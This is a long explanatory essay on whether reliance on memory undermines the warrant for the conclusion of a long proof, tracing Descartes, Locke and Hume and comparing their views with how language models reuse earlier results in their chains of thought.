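# Memory in Long Proofs and in Language-Model Chains of Thought

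## The question about long proofs and chains of thought

A demonstration is a proof that reaches its conclusion by a series of steps, each following from what came before. Most people cannot hold every step of a long demonstration in mind at once, so by the time they reach the conclusion they rely on memory for the early steps. Philosophers have disagreed since the seventeenth century about how this reliance affects the warrant for the conclusion. Warrant is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not the believer can state it; "justification" often has the same broad sense.

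Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write something that looks similar before they answer a hard question. This intermediate text, called a chain of thought, can run to many thousands of words, and its later passages use results from earlier ones. Does the model relate to its early results as a person relates to the early steps of a proof? This question is about memory and justification, and it is easiest to understand through a small proof.

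### A proof that reuses its first step

The following version of Euclid's argument that there are infinitely many primes has six steps. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself.

1. Every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor. To see this, take its smallest divisor greater than 1. If that divisor were not prime, some smaller number greater than 1 would divide it, and would therefore divide the original number too. But then the divisor was not the smallest.
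2. Suppose there are only finitely many primes, and list them all.
3. Multiply the primes on the list together and add 1. Call the result N.
4. Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides N.
5. N is greater than 1, since 2 is on the list and N is therefore at least 3.
6. By step 1, N has a prime factor. By step 4, that factor is not on the list. So the list left out a prime, and the supposition in step 2 is false.

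Step 6 needs only the first sentence of step 1. By then the reader has spent a few steps on products and remainders and is no longer thinking about smallest divisors. Most readers do not go back. They accept that N has a prime factor because they settled the general point a minute ago, and if asked why it is true, many would have to rebuild the argument or look back up the page. In a proof this short, the lapse does not matter. In a sixty-page proof, the reader may have worked through the lemma (an intermediate result that later steps use) a week earlier and may no longer be able to recall its proof.

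At step 6, a reader could still remember the proposition from step 1, their confidence in it or the reason for it. The proposition is that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor. The confidence is how sure the reader was after finishing the argument, and the reason is the argument about smallest divisors. People can forget one of these and keep another. Those who use a theorem from school usually remember the statement and are confident in it but could not give the proof. Someone can also remember the statement but forget whether it was a theorem or a guess, or remember the smallest-divisor trick but forget whether the result covers the number 1.

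Epistemologists treat forgetting the reason for a belief as a distinct problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* lists as the problem of forgotten evidence. The problem also arises outside mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* introduces it with an eyewitness to a strange event. Having seen the event does not fully explain how the witness knows about it now, because something has to connect the past seeing with the present confidence. *About Time (and Place and Memory)* distinguishes two accounts of that connection. On a time-slice view, only how things are at the moment of step 6 bears directly on whether the reader is justified at step 6, so the argument for step 1 counts only through the evidence that memory supplies at that moment. On a historical view, the past can count directly, so the argument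 might still support step 6 even if the reader has forgotten it.

The infinity of the primes is a standard example of something people know a priori, that is, with a warrant that does not rest on sense experience. But if step 6 of the proof depends on an unspoken premise such as "I proved step 1 a moment ago", the reader's warrant for the theorem rests partly on a claim about their own past, which nobody knows a priori. The philosopher Tyler Burge denies that memory has to supply such a premise. He uses the term "preservative memory" for memory that makes an earlier step available without adding a premise about the past.

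### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the process. The model turns the text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and passes them through a stack of layers. What the layers do depends on weights, which are set in training and do not change while the model writes. After the last layer, the model estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. One run of this computation is called a forward pass. The system picks a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and the longer text becomes the input to the next pass.

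Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the loop in a formula. Let S(0) be the user's question and S(k) the text after k passes. Let M stand for the model together with the choice of a token, so that M(S(k)) is the single token that comes out when S(k) goes in. Then:

S(k+1) = S(k) followed by M(S(k))

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem small enough to work through by hand. Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. How many does he have now? Suppose the model works in symbols and each symbol is one token.

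| Pass | Text after the question | Token the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (none) | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | × |
| 3 | 2 × | 3 |
| 4 | 2 × 3 | = |
| 5 | 2 × 3 = | 6 |
| 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 | ; |
| 7 | 2 × 3 = 6 ; | 5 |
| 8 | 2 × 3 = 6 ; 5 | + |
| 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 ; 5 + | 6 |
| 10 | 2 × 3 = 6 ; 5 + 6 | = |
| 11 | 2 × 3 = 6 ; 5 + 6 = | 11 |

Pass 9 corresponds to step 6 in the proof, because there the model uses a result it reached earlier. The text preserves the proposition symbol for symbol, but it doesn't record the model's confidence, so a 6 chosen with probability 0.98 at pass 5 looks the same as one chosen with probability 0.55. The reason for the 6, "2 × 3 =", is also still in the text, but this doesn't show that the model used it at pass 9, since the line would read the same whether the model copied the 6 or multiplied again.

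The model needs the intermediate steps because its fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can carry out in one pass. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys theory and experiments on this limit. Once the model writes a result down, the next pass can start from it and use all the layers for what follows.

Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a simple program in place of the model. The program computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems, and appends one number to a list per cycle: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get 42, it multiplies each of the five earlier numbers by its counterpart in the reversed list and adds the products: 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The last entry depends on every earlier one, but the list alone does not show the rule that produced it.

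### From worked examples in prompts to reasoning models

Researchers had models write out intermediate work before the phrase "chain of thought" caught on. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credits Nye and colleagues with an earlier version, "scratchpads", which they tried mainly on computer programs. The phrase comes from Wei and colleagues, who put eight worked examples with written-out reasoning before a question and let the model continue in the same manner. With this prompt, PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time, set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Wei and colleagues compared the text to human thinking from the start, choosing the name because the text "mimics a step-by-step thought process".

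Two of their control experiments bear on memory. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra passes but no content. In the other, it gave its reasoning only after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than a prompt with no reasoning. So in these models the gain came from writing the steps in words before the answer.

Developers next began training models to write long chains of thought without any examples in the prompt. Epoch AI, a research group, dates the first of these reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, to September 2024. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flagship models of three leading developers reason by default and that users can no longer switch this reasoning off. The researchers also gave school mathematics problems to 29 open-weight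 models, whose weights anyone can download, and told them to show no working under any circumstances. The models still answered at length a third of the time.

The length of a chain varies widely with the model and the problem. *BoundaryEvo* (2026) reports a median of 36,900 reasoning tokens for a small model on problems from AIME 2026, an American school mathematics competition. Further training cut the median to 17,400 and raised accuracy from 84.0 to 93.3 percent. The model in *Ring-Zero* (2026) averaged 6,368 tokens on AIME problems that it and four other models all solved, less than half of what the others used. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) found that on tasks GPT-5.2 could not do without reasoning, its token count grew in proportion to the size of the input.

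The figures are higher in research mathematics and formal proof. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service in which a model writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A single turn may produce up to 300,000 tokens. Over a long mathematics run, the context, which is all the tokens the model can draw on at each step, grew from about 45,000 tokens to 440,000. Only part of that is reasoning, since the context also holds instructions and tool output. In 11 runs, the conversation outgrew the available space and the model continued from a summary, which is called compaction.

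Some systems also delete reasoning on purpose. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, explains that in ordinary conversation the system discards the reasoning from earlier turns whenever the user sends a new message, but keeps all of it when working with tools. After a deletion, the model can still see its earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them, much like someone who remembers a theorem from school but has forgotten the proof.

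### What the comparison asks

When a model at token 5,000 uses a result it wrote at token 50, is that relevantly like a person reusing a lemma? This distance is ordinary by 2026 measurements, and many chains are several times as long. Brains and computer chips differ in many ways that have no bearing on proof. A similarity or difference is relevant here if it affects whether the later step is as well supported as the earlier one was.

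A model may still need memory even though its whole text goes into every pass. Levy and colleagues compare it to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets to what it was when they came in, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. They never remember having proved anything, so when they find "every number greater than 1 has a prime factor" on the board, they must either trust it or start again. People use notes to supplement what they remember, but on this account the tokens are all that a model keeps from one pass to the next. Beckmann and Butlin think the connection between passes is much richer, because a model also uses vectors that it computed at earlier tokens.

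The comparison between a person's memory in a long proof and a model's chain of thought depends partly on what the model carries forward besides the visible text. It also depends on how exactly the model retains an early result, since people often reconstruct what they remember, and on whether the written steps contain the reasons that actually produced the result. The comparison may also be weaker for long chains, because small errors might accumulate over thousands of tokens.

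These questions do not depend on whether models are conscious. A conscious mathematician can misremember step 1, and being conscious does not fix the proof. Beckmann and Butlin similarly argue that it matters which entity, if any, has the mind in a language model, even if no such entity is conscious.

Belief is harder to set aside, because warrant in the ordinary sense belongs to beliefs, and not everyone agrees that models have beliefs or even that they reason. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that the standard definitions of reasoning do not fit what these systems compute. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes the opposite view in its title, but it also denies that models know or understand in the demanding sense that requires mental states. Part of the question remains whichever view is right. If the result at token 50 was correct and well supported,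 does the process that leads from there to token 5,000 preserve that support? Anyone deciding whether to rely on the final answer needs to know this.

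## Descartes and Locke on memory in long demonstrations

René Descartes thought that people forget the early steps of long reasoning, and that a good method could remedy this. He describes the remedy most fully in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach translated into English in 1954. He probably wrote it in the 1620s, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Method* (2020), he planned thirty-six rules but stopped at the twenty-first. In the *Meditations* of 1641, he argued that only knowledge of God lets us remain certain of a conclusion once we have forgotten its proof. John Locke, writing half a century later, thought that the permanence of mathematical truths was enough.

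### Intuition, deduction and the chain

In Rule 3, Descartes accepts two sources of certain knowledge, intuition and deduction. Intuition is a grasp so clear and easy that it leaves an attentive mind no room for doubt, as when someone sees that a triangle has just three sides. Deduction draws a necessary conclusion from things already known with certainty. The two overlap in short inferences. To conclude that 2 + 2 equals 3 + 1, a person must see that each sum makes 4 and that the conclusion follows, and can see all of this in one act of attention.

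Descartes compares a long deduction to a chain with too many links to take in at a glance. A person can still know that the last link connects with the first if they have followed the chain link by link and remember that each link joined the next. So deduction, unlike intuition, does not require everything to be evident at the moment of concluding. Descartes describes it as "borrowing its certainty from memory". In the proof about primes, a reader at step 6 sees that the list left out a prime and remembers that the earlier steps were correct.

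In Rule 7 he is more cautious. He says that some chains of inference are too long for people to remember in full, and that people in a hurry skip links without noticing. The least omission, he writes, "breaks the chain and destroys all the certainty of the conclusion". By this demanding standard, one skipped link in a sixty-page proof leaves the reader with no certainty about the conclusion.

### Running through the series again

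To rely less on memory, Descartes goes through a long demonstration repeatedly. He supposes that he has learnt, one at a time, how magnitude A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. He does not yet see how A relates to E, and he can work it out only if he remembers all four relations. So he runs through them several times, grasping each relation while already moving to the next, until he passes from first to last so quickly that he leaves "hardly any parts to the care of memory" and seems to see the whole at once. Rule 11 repeats the example almost word for word.

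Rule 6, in the translation in Descartes' *Philosophical Essays and Correspondence*, gives numbers for such a series: 3, 6, 12, 24, 48, each double the one before. Someone who has learnt the four relations separately has to recall four 2s and multiply them, 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, to find that the last number is sixteen times the first. If they forget one of the 2s, they get 8, which would make the last number 24. After a few run-throughs, they can go "double, four times, eight times, sixteen times" in one sweep, keeping only a running total.

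This series takes less memory than most proofs do. Because every step is a doubling, a person can forget the individual relations and remember only to double four times. The series 3, 6, 30, 90, 360 has no such shortcut, and the steps of a demonstration usually differ from one another as these do. The doubling series does take more memory than the chain in one respect, because a person needs the relations themselves to know that 48 is sixteen times 3, while remembering that every link held is enough to know that the two ends of a chain connect.

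Descartes also uses the numbers to show how dividing a problem reduces what the mind must attend to. Given 3 and 6, it is easy to find the next term. Given 3 and 12, finding the 6 between them is harder, because one has to consider both ends and the proportion between them at once. (The middle number multiplied by itself must equal 3 × 12.) Finding both 6 and 12 between 3 and 24 means attending to three things at once. Finding three numbers between 3 and 48 is easier than it looks, because the problem can be divided. One first finds the 12 in the middle, since 12 × 12 = 3 × 48, then the 6 between 3 and 12 and the 24 between 12 and 48. Each part takes less attention than the whole, partly because one holds the 12 in memory for later while working on the 6.

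Running through a series repeatedly may remove the reliance on memory when the series is only four doublings long. Descartes says in Rule 11 that the mind intuits a finished deduction if it is simple, and intuition requires the whole to be present at once. A practised person may well see the way from 3 to 48 like that. But Descartes concedes in the same rule that nobody can grasp a complex deduction all at once, and that its certainty then depends on memory. In his account, running through it repeatedly still leaves a few parts to memory, and the thinker only seems to intuit the whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the series kept growing, a person would lose track of some inferences however often they went over it.

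Repeating a long demonstration, then, only shortens the time for which the reader relies on memory. It might cut the time between proving a step and using it from an hour to a few seconds, which makes forgetting less likely, but the first step is still out of view by the end of the sweep. Repetition also fits the account of memory in Rule 12, which Palmer (1997) explains in *Descartes' Rules and the Workings of the Mind*. In that account, memory is a part of the brain that takes on shapes, as wax takes the impression of a seal, and holds them for a while. Going over a proof again renews the impressions before they fade, but it does this for bad steps as well as good ones. A reader who skipped a step on the first pass may notice the gap on the second, but a fallacy that looked self-evident the first time will probably still look self-evident the tenth time.

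Rule 16 adds writing as another aid. Descartes recommends concise symbols for whatever the mind is not currently attending to, so that "we shall leave absolutely nothing to memory". A written 12 is more reliable than a remembered one, but anyone who returns to it still relies on having worked it out properly and written it down correctly. Writing down a result guards against forgetting it but does not establish why the person is entitled to use it. Tyler Burge later returned to the *Rules* to address that question.

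### The triangle after attention moves on

In the *Meditations*, Descartes raises a harder worry. Someone might remember a proof accurately and still have reason to doubt its conclusion. His example is the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, or 180 degrees. One short proof starts with a line through the top corner, parallel to the base. The angle between this line and the triangle's left side equals the angle at the bottom left, and the same holds on the right. These two angles and the one at the top together form a straight line, so they add up to 180 degrees.

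While Descartes attends to a proof like this, he cannot help believing the theorem. But he writes in the Fifth Meditation (LibreTexts, *Meditations 5 and 6*) that he cannot keep his mind on one thing continually. Once he turns away, he has only the theorem and the memory of having seen it clearly, so he can begin to doubt it. His nature might make him go wrong even about what seems most evident, and he has been sure before of things that he later rejected. If he could not answer this doubt, he would have "only shifting and changeable opinions".

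His answer is that God exists and is not a deceiver, from which he infers that whatever he perceives clearly is true. After that, the theorem is safe even when the proof is out of mind, because he can reason as follows:

1. I remember perceiving clearly that the angles add up to 180 degrees.
2. Whatever I perceive clearly is true.
3. So the angles add up to 180 degrees.

The original proof was about parallel lines, whereas the first step of this one is a claim about Descartes's own past. Burge thinks memory does not have to supply premises of that kind.

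Descartes accepted that this leaves unbelievers worse off. When objectors pointed out that an atheist can be clearly aware of the triangle theorem, he agreed but denied that this awareness (*cognitio*) was true knowledge (*scientia*), in a reply that D'Amato (2012) quotes in *What is the Cartesian Circle?* Someone can always suggest that the atheist is deceived about what seems evident, and the atheist has no way to remove the doubt. Doney (1970) notes in *Descartes's conception of perfect knowledge* that Descartes told a critic he had meant only conclusions people reach by demonstration, like the triangle theorem, and not evident truths such as his own existence.

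### Does God guarantee memory?

The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that this looks circular. Descartes trusts his clear perceptions because God exists, and he is sure that God exists because he perceives it clearly. In his reply (*Objections III and IV, and Replies*), Descartes distinguishes perceiving something clearly from remembering having done so. At first, people are sure that God exists because they are attending to the arguments. Afterwards, it is enough to remember having perceived this clearly, but only because they know that God is no deceiver. Nelson and Nolan (2015), in *Circle, Cartesian*, call his treatments of the problem "brief and cryptic", and there is a vast literature on them.

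On one reading of Descartes, God guarantees memory. Welch (1983), in *Doubt, certainty, and the Cartesian Circle*, attributes this reading to A. K. Stout, who proposed it in 1929, and to Willis Doney's *The Cartesian Circle* (1955). In Doney's version, a clear perception needs no guarantee while it lasts, but a later memory of it does. Descartes can therefore prove that God exists by present perception alone, and then rely on God to guarantee his memories of other proofs. The argument is not circular, because the proof of God's existence doesn't depend on memory.

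Descartes worries at the start of the *Meditations* that he might go wrong even in adding two and three or counting the sides of a square. Doney explains that both operations take time, so memory can fail during them. A person who made such a mistake could have noticed, by paying attention, that the answer depended partly on memory. Nobody can detect a mistake of the senses by paying attention, because a dream may seem just like waking experience.

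The reading works only if a person can hold the whole proof of God in view at once. Stout thought this was possible because the proofs in the *Meditations* are short without their preliminaries. He also distinguished the retention that holds a short argument together from the recollection of an argument finished earlier, and said that only recollection needs God's backing. This gives Rule 7 a new use, because a thinker who has run through the proof of God often enough would no longer need to recollect its parts. But once attention moves on from that proof too, God's existence becomes one more remembered conclusion. D'Amato asks whether a person would have to keep the argument for God in mind to know anything else.

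Harry Frankfurt rejected the memory reading in 1962, partly because of two texts that Welch quotes. In the Second Replies, Descartes asks whether people can be certain of a conclusion while they recollect having deduced it from evident principles, and he adds that "this remembrance must be assumed". If Descartes is assuming that the memory is accurate, he must be asking something else. Frankfurt proposes that he is asking whether having once proved a theorem entitles a person to be certain of it now. The other text is a conversation with a student, Frans Burman, who suggested that his memory might deceive him even if a truthful God guaranteed his intellect. Descartes replied that he had nothing to say about memory, and that people must find out from experience whether theirs is good and make notes if they doubt it. He would hardly have said this if he believed he had proved that memory is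 reliable.

The texts and common experience both favour Frankfurt's reading. People sometimes misremember what they have proved, so a guarantee that they never do would be false. But his reading brings back the circle. If God guarantees the truth of clear perceptions, and not just the memory of them, then Descartes seems to need the guarantee while he is still proving that God exists. Frankfurt did not avoid this problem by supposing that Descartes took the truth of clear perceptions for granted. John Nelson read him that way, but Frankfurt objected in *A reply to Mr. Nelson* (1965) that the opinion was foreign to his interpretation.

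Bernard Williams suggested that Descartes was defending a rule for accepting beliefs, which D'Amato gives as "accept that which was at any time clearly and distinctly perceived". This rule would let a person keep believing the triangle theorem when the proof is no longer in mind, without thinking about God at every moment. Williams thought the defence was sound in structure but failed because the proofs of God are invalid. Anyone who agrees with him about those proofs needs another answer to Frankfurt's question.

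### Locke on the length of proofs

Locke looked for an answer that does not depend on God. *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) defines knowledge as the perception that ideas agree or disagree. In intuitive knowledge the mind sees the agreement directly, while in demonstrative knowledge it needs intermediate ideas. For example, geometers cannot directly compare the three angles of a triangle with two right angles, so they look for other angles to compare with both. In the parallel-line proof, these are the angles along the line through the top corner.

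Locke thinks that demonstration removes doubt but is inferior to intuition (Book IV, chapter ii, sections 5 to 7). A demonstrated truth was open to doubt before it was proved, whereas an intuitive truth never is. A long proof is also less clear. Locke compares it to a face "reflected by several mirrors one to another", where each reflection is dimmer than the last and weak eyes eventually have trouble recognising the face. A long proof is also more open to error, because the person has to keep every step exactly in mind without leaving any out. Each step must be intuitively evident, since otherwise it would need its own proof. In long deductions people's memory sometimes fails, and they take falsehoods for demonstrated truths.

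Dimness and omission are different problems. A long proof may fully support its theorem even though the person feels less sure of it than of a short one, just as a faint reflection of a face is still a reflection of that face. Dimness also comes on gradually, and David Hume later built an argument on this kind of gradual loss. Leaving out a single step, like breaking one link in Descartes' chain, can immediately leave the person with no proof at all, however confident they feel.

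### Locke's change of mind

Despite these weaknesses, Locke counts a theorem as knowledge even after the person has forgotten the proof. His motive appears in Book IV, chapter i, section 8, where he defines actual knowledge as the mind's present view of how its ideas are related. If this were the only kind, even the most learned person would know only one truth at a time, because nobody can think clearly about more than one thing at once. So Locke adds habitual knowledge, which covers truths that a person once perceived and now accepts without hesitation whenever they come up.

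Section 9 divides habitual knowledge into two degrees. In the first, a person sees the relation afresh each time, as with the three sides of a triangle. In the second, they remember having been convinced but no longer have the proof. Locke says he used to place this second degree between opinion and knowledge. Such a person seemed to him to believe their memory rather than really know, although their assurance was better than belief on someone else's word. On reflection he decided that it "comes not short of perfect certainty".

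Locke changed his mind because he came to think that the person still has a proof, though a different one. It relies on the idea that the same things always stand in the same relations, instead of on the angles along the parallel line. The person remembers having been certain that a triangle's angles equal two right angles, sees that if this was ever true it is always true, and so is certain of it now. Locke concludes that "what he once knew to be true, he will always know to be true", as long as he can remember having known it. His example is Isaac Newton, who surely knows that a proposition in his own book is true when he reads it, even without the long chain of reasoning in view.

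The argument has much the same form as the one in the Fifth Meditation:

| | What memory supplies | What links the past to the present |
|---|---|---|
| Descartes | I perceived the theorem clearly | Whatever I perceive clearly is true |
| Locke | I knew the theorem | Whatever was once true of the same ideas is always true |

Locke's link is easier to accept than Descartes', but it accomplishes less. It rules out one way an accurate memory can lead to a false belief. Someone who saw at noon that a shop was open may be wrong to think it is open at eight, because it may have closed since. A triangle's properties cannot change in this way, so the argument does show that the theorem stays true.

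The permanence of triangles does not show that a person who has forgotten the proof still knows the theorem. People who have forgotten a proof worry that it had a gap or that their memory is mistaken, and permanence has no bearing on either. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found an error in 1890. A later proof established that the theorem is true. A mathematician who, in 1885, remembered following Kempe's argument therefore had a true belief about an unchanging relation, but did not know on that basis that four colours were enough.

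Locke could reply that this mathematician never knew the theorem and therefore cannot remember knowing it. He defines remembering as the revival of past knowledge, so on his definition anyone who remembers knowing something did know it. But a person may only seem to remember knowing something. Remembering a sound proof can feel exactly like remembering Kempe's, and Locke does not explain what entitles someone to assume that their proof was sound.

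The permanence of mathematical truths also cannot explain why Locke ranks a person's own memory above another person's word. A theorem stays true whoever proved it, so its permanence supports relying on a friend's report of a proof just as much as relying on one's own memory. If remembering a proof is better than hearing about one, the advantage must come from memory itself.

Locke also argues that without this principle there would be no general knowledge in mathematics, because a geometer who had proved the theorem for one triangle would have to prove it again for the next. But geometers extend a proof to other triangles by noticing that it uses nothing peculiar to the one on the page, which they can do while the proof is still in view. The proof's generality therefore does not show that a person may rely on the proof after forgetting it.

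Still, it is hard to deny that Newton knows the propositions in his book, because otherwise working mathematicians would know almost none of the theorems they use. Locke says that Newton knows such a proposition as certainly as a witness who remembers seeing one man wound another knows that it happened. He then admits that memory is often less clear than perception and decays in everyone with time, and gives this as another reason why demonstration is inferior to intuition. He does not mention that if Newton's warrant is like the witness's, it depends partly on a fact about Newton's own past and so is no longer purely a priori.

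## Hume on losing confidence as reasoning gets longer

Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that people should never be fully certain of a demonstration, even when they can see every step, because they sometimes make mistakes. He then argued that if they followed their doubts about their own judgement all the way, they would end up believing nothing. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, calls these the Uncertainty Argument and the Regress Argument. The length of a proof matters only to the Uncertainty Argument, because the Regress Argument, if it worked, would apply just as well to a proof with one step.

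### Keeping a record of mistakes

Hume grants that the rules of mathematics are "certain and infallible", but says people misapply them. He therefore treats reason as a cause that normally produces truth but sometimes fails. In his view, anyone who reaches a conclusion should consider how often their understanding has been right or wrong before, and how intricate the question is. In this way, he says, "all knowledge degenerates into probability".

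Millican illustrates this with a quadratic equation. If someone has solved such equations correctly 95 percent of the time, and a mistake in this one would cost them $1,000, they should be willing to pay up to $50 to insure against it. A correct solution could not have been otherwise, so the 5 percent measures only the person's reliability.

Hume gives three cases. The first is a mathematician who has just discovered a proof and does not yet trust it completely. The mathematician's confidence grows with each run through the proof, increases further when friends approve, and is greatest when the whole learned world agrees. Descartes recommended going over a proof repeatedly so that less would depend on memory, whereas Hume treats each run that turns up no mistake as further evidence that there is none.

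Hume says that merchants do not rely on the certainty of numbers either, but arrange their accounts so that the result is more reliable than the clerk who produced it. He probably has double-entry bookkeeping in mind, in which the clerk enters every transaction twice and the two sets of totals must agree. If the clerk miscopies a figure on one side, the totals differ.

The last case is a long addition, which everyone admits is only probable. Hume imagines removing numbers from it one by one until just two are left. Nobody can say when the sum becomes certain, and he thinks certainty and probability are too different to shade into each other, so he concludes that even the shortest sum is only probable. This argument is weak, because children and adults are different even though there is no exact day on which a child becomes an adult. Hume also argues that if every single addition were certain,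 the total would be certain too. But a person can add each pair of numbers perfectly and still skip a line, which is the kind of omission that worried Locke. So the uncertainty of a long sum does not make it uncertain that 2 + 3 = 5. The Uncertainty Argument doesn't need that conclusion, because long reasoning gives people plenty of other chances to make mistakes.

### How fast errors add up

Hume gives no formula, but Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, trace back to him the idea that the risk of error compounds from step to step. Let e be the probability of a mistake at any one step, and suppose that mistakes at different steps are independent. The probability of getting one step right is 1 − e, so the probability of getting n steps right is:

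(1 − e)^n

| Steps | e = 0.01 | e = 0.001 | e = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.368 | 0.905 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.00005 | 0.368 |

If someone makes an average of one mistake per thousand steps, their proof is more likely than not to contain a mistake once it has 693 steps. Someone who makes a tenth as many mistakes can write a proof about ten times as long before reaching the same point.

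Schechter (2013), in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, turns this into an argument about justification. A person starts from a single premise they are justified in believing and makes a huge number of simple inferences, all correct. They have no reason to suspect any particular step, but they know that they sometimes slip, so they should think it likely that they slipped somewhere. Schechter concludes that they are not justified in believing the result. He thinks this also explains what Locke noticed when he compared a long proof to a face that gets dimmer as it is reflected from mirror to mirror. A correctly deduced conclusion is as true as its premises, however long the deduction, so the dimness must come from the person knowing that they make mistakes.

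One could adapt what Timothy Williamson says about knowledge and reply that such a person is justified in believing the conclusion but not in believing that they are justified. Schechter answers with an example from Adam Elga. A pilot works out a heading correctly but then learns that the plane is high enough that lack of oxygen may be impairing their arithmetic. Turning the plane without checking would be irresponsible, which is hard to explain if the pilot was already fully justified in believing the heading. The example is persuasive, though the pilot has a specific reason to expect errors and most mathematicians have only a general one.

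The figures in the table depend on the assumptions that mistakes are independent, that nobody checks the work, and that the conclusion needs every step.

Mistakes are often not independent. Imagine a clerk who gets 1 percent of steps wrong on one day in ten, when tired, and never makes a mistake otherwise. The average error rate is 0.001, as in the middle column. But the chance of completing 1,000 steps in a day without a mistake is 0.900 instead of 0.368, because the mistakes are concentrated on the bad days. If we know only that each step has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, the chance of getting 100 steps right could be anywhere from 0.9 to 0.999. For 1,000 steps it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.999, so we can't usefully estimate it from the error rate alone.

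Checking matters at least as much. If a second reading corrects nine mistakes in ten, e falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the chance of 1,000 correct steps rises from 0.368 to 0.905. This requires the second reading to catch what the first one missed, and people who reread their own work often miss the same thing twice. The friends of Hume's mathematician are useful because they may have different blind spots. In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2019) considers how mathematicians assess proofs reliably even though proofs are complex and fragile. Schechter mentions that mathematicians also test theorems against examples, and that when they believe they have a proof, there usually is a proof of that result or a related one.

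The last assumption fails when a conclusion has more than one line of support. Viteri and DeDeo compare a single chain of 2k steps with two independent arguments of k steps each, either of which would be enough. With e = 0.001 and k = 100, the probability that the single chain contains a mistake is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 percent. The probability that both shorter arguments contain a mistake is (1 − 0.999^100)², or about 0.9 percent.

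Viteri and DeDeo also mapped which claims depend on which in 48 proofs written for Coq, a program that checks proofs, and in four texts by human authors, including Euclid and Andrew Wiles. In the resulting networks, some claims are used hundreds of times more often than average. They then modelled a reader whose confidence spreads along the links in both directions, so that a believable conclusion also counts in favour of the steps leading to it. With an error rate of 1 percent per step, the modelled reader's confidence in the four-colour theorem, whose network has 12,407 claims, was 0.989. For a single chain of that length, (1 − e)^n is practically zero.

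This result explains why mathematicians feel sure of long proofs, but it does less to show that they should. Viteri and DeDeo say that they are describing how people come to believe proofs, and that a proof with a mistake in it might produce the same confidence. A network of claims also differs from a set of independent arguments, because its claims can depend on one another. In the proof that there are infinitely many primes, step 6 uses both step 1 and step 4, and fails if either does. Extra lines of reasoning reduce the risk only when each would be enough on its own, as when a theorem has two different proofs. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) works out such a case, in which every additional proof path that mathematicians accept makes the theorem more probable.

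Even when all three assumptions hold, (1 − e)^n is only the probability that the proof has no mistakes. A theorem can be true even if its proof has a mistake, as with Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem. Anyone applying the formula to a language model's chain of thought has to check the same assumptions.

### Doubts about doubts

The Regress Argument starts from a person's estimate of their own reliability. Someone who estimates that they are right 95 percent of the time has made another judgement, which could also be wrong. Hume says that we are "oblig'd by our reason" to allow for this, then to allow for a mistake in the allowance, and so on forever. Each new doubt weakens the original belief a little. He reasons that nothing finite can survive being reduced endlessly, and concludes that "nothing of the original probability" can remain in the end.

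Hume uses "nothing" to mean having no opinion either way. On a modern scale, a probability of zero would mean certainty that the theorem is false, which would be an odd result of doubting oneself. Millican reconstructs Hume's scale by subtracting the failures from the successes and dividing by the total, so 95 successes and 5 failures give 0.9, and equal numbers of each give 0.

The argument needs each new doubt to lower confidence, and it needs endless lowering to end at zero. Neither has to happen.

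Suppose the person is unsure of the 95 percent and thinks their real reliability is equally likely to be 93 or 97 percent. The average is still 95, so they should be as confident as before. As Schechter says, people have no general reason to think their confidence is too high rather than too low. The Uncertainty Argument is different because it starts from complete certainty, and confidence can only go down from there. This may be why Hume expected every later correction to lower it too. Millican traces a related objection to Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher of Hume's time. If people check their record and find that they are reliable, they should become more confident, even though the check is only probable.

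Being unsure of the error rate can even justify more confidence in a long proof. Suppose the error rate per step, e, is equally likely to be 0 or 0.002, which averages 0.001. The chance that 1,000 steps are all correct is 1 if e is 0 and about 0.135 if e is 0.002, so the average is about 0.568, compared with 0.368 when e is known to be 0.001.

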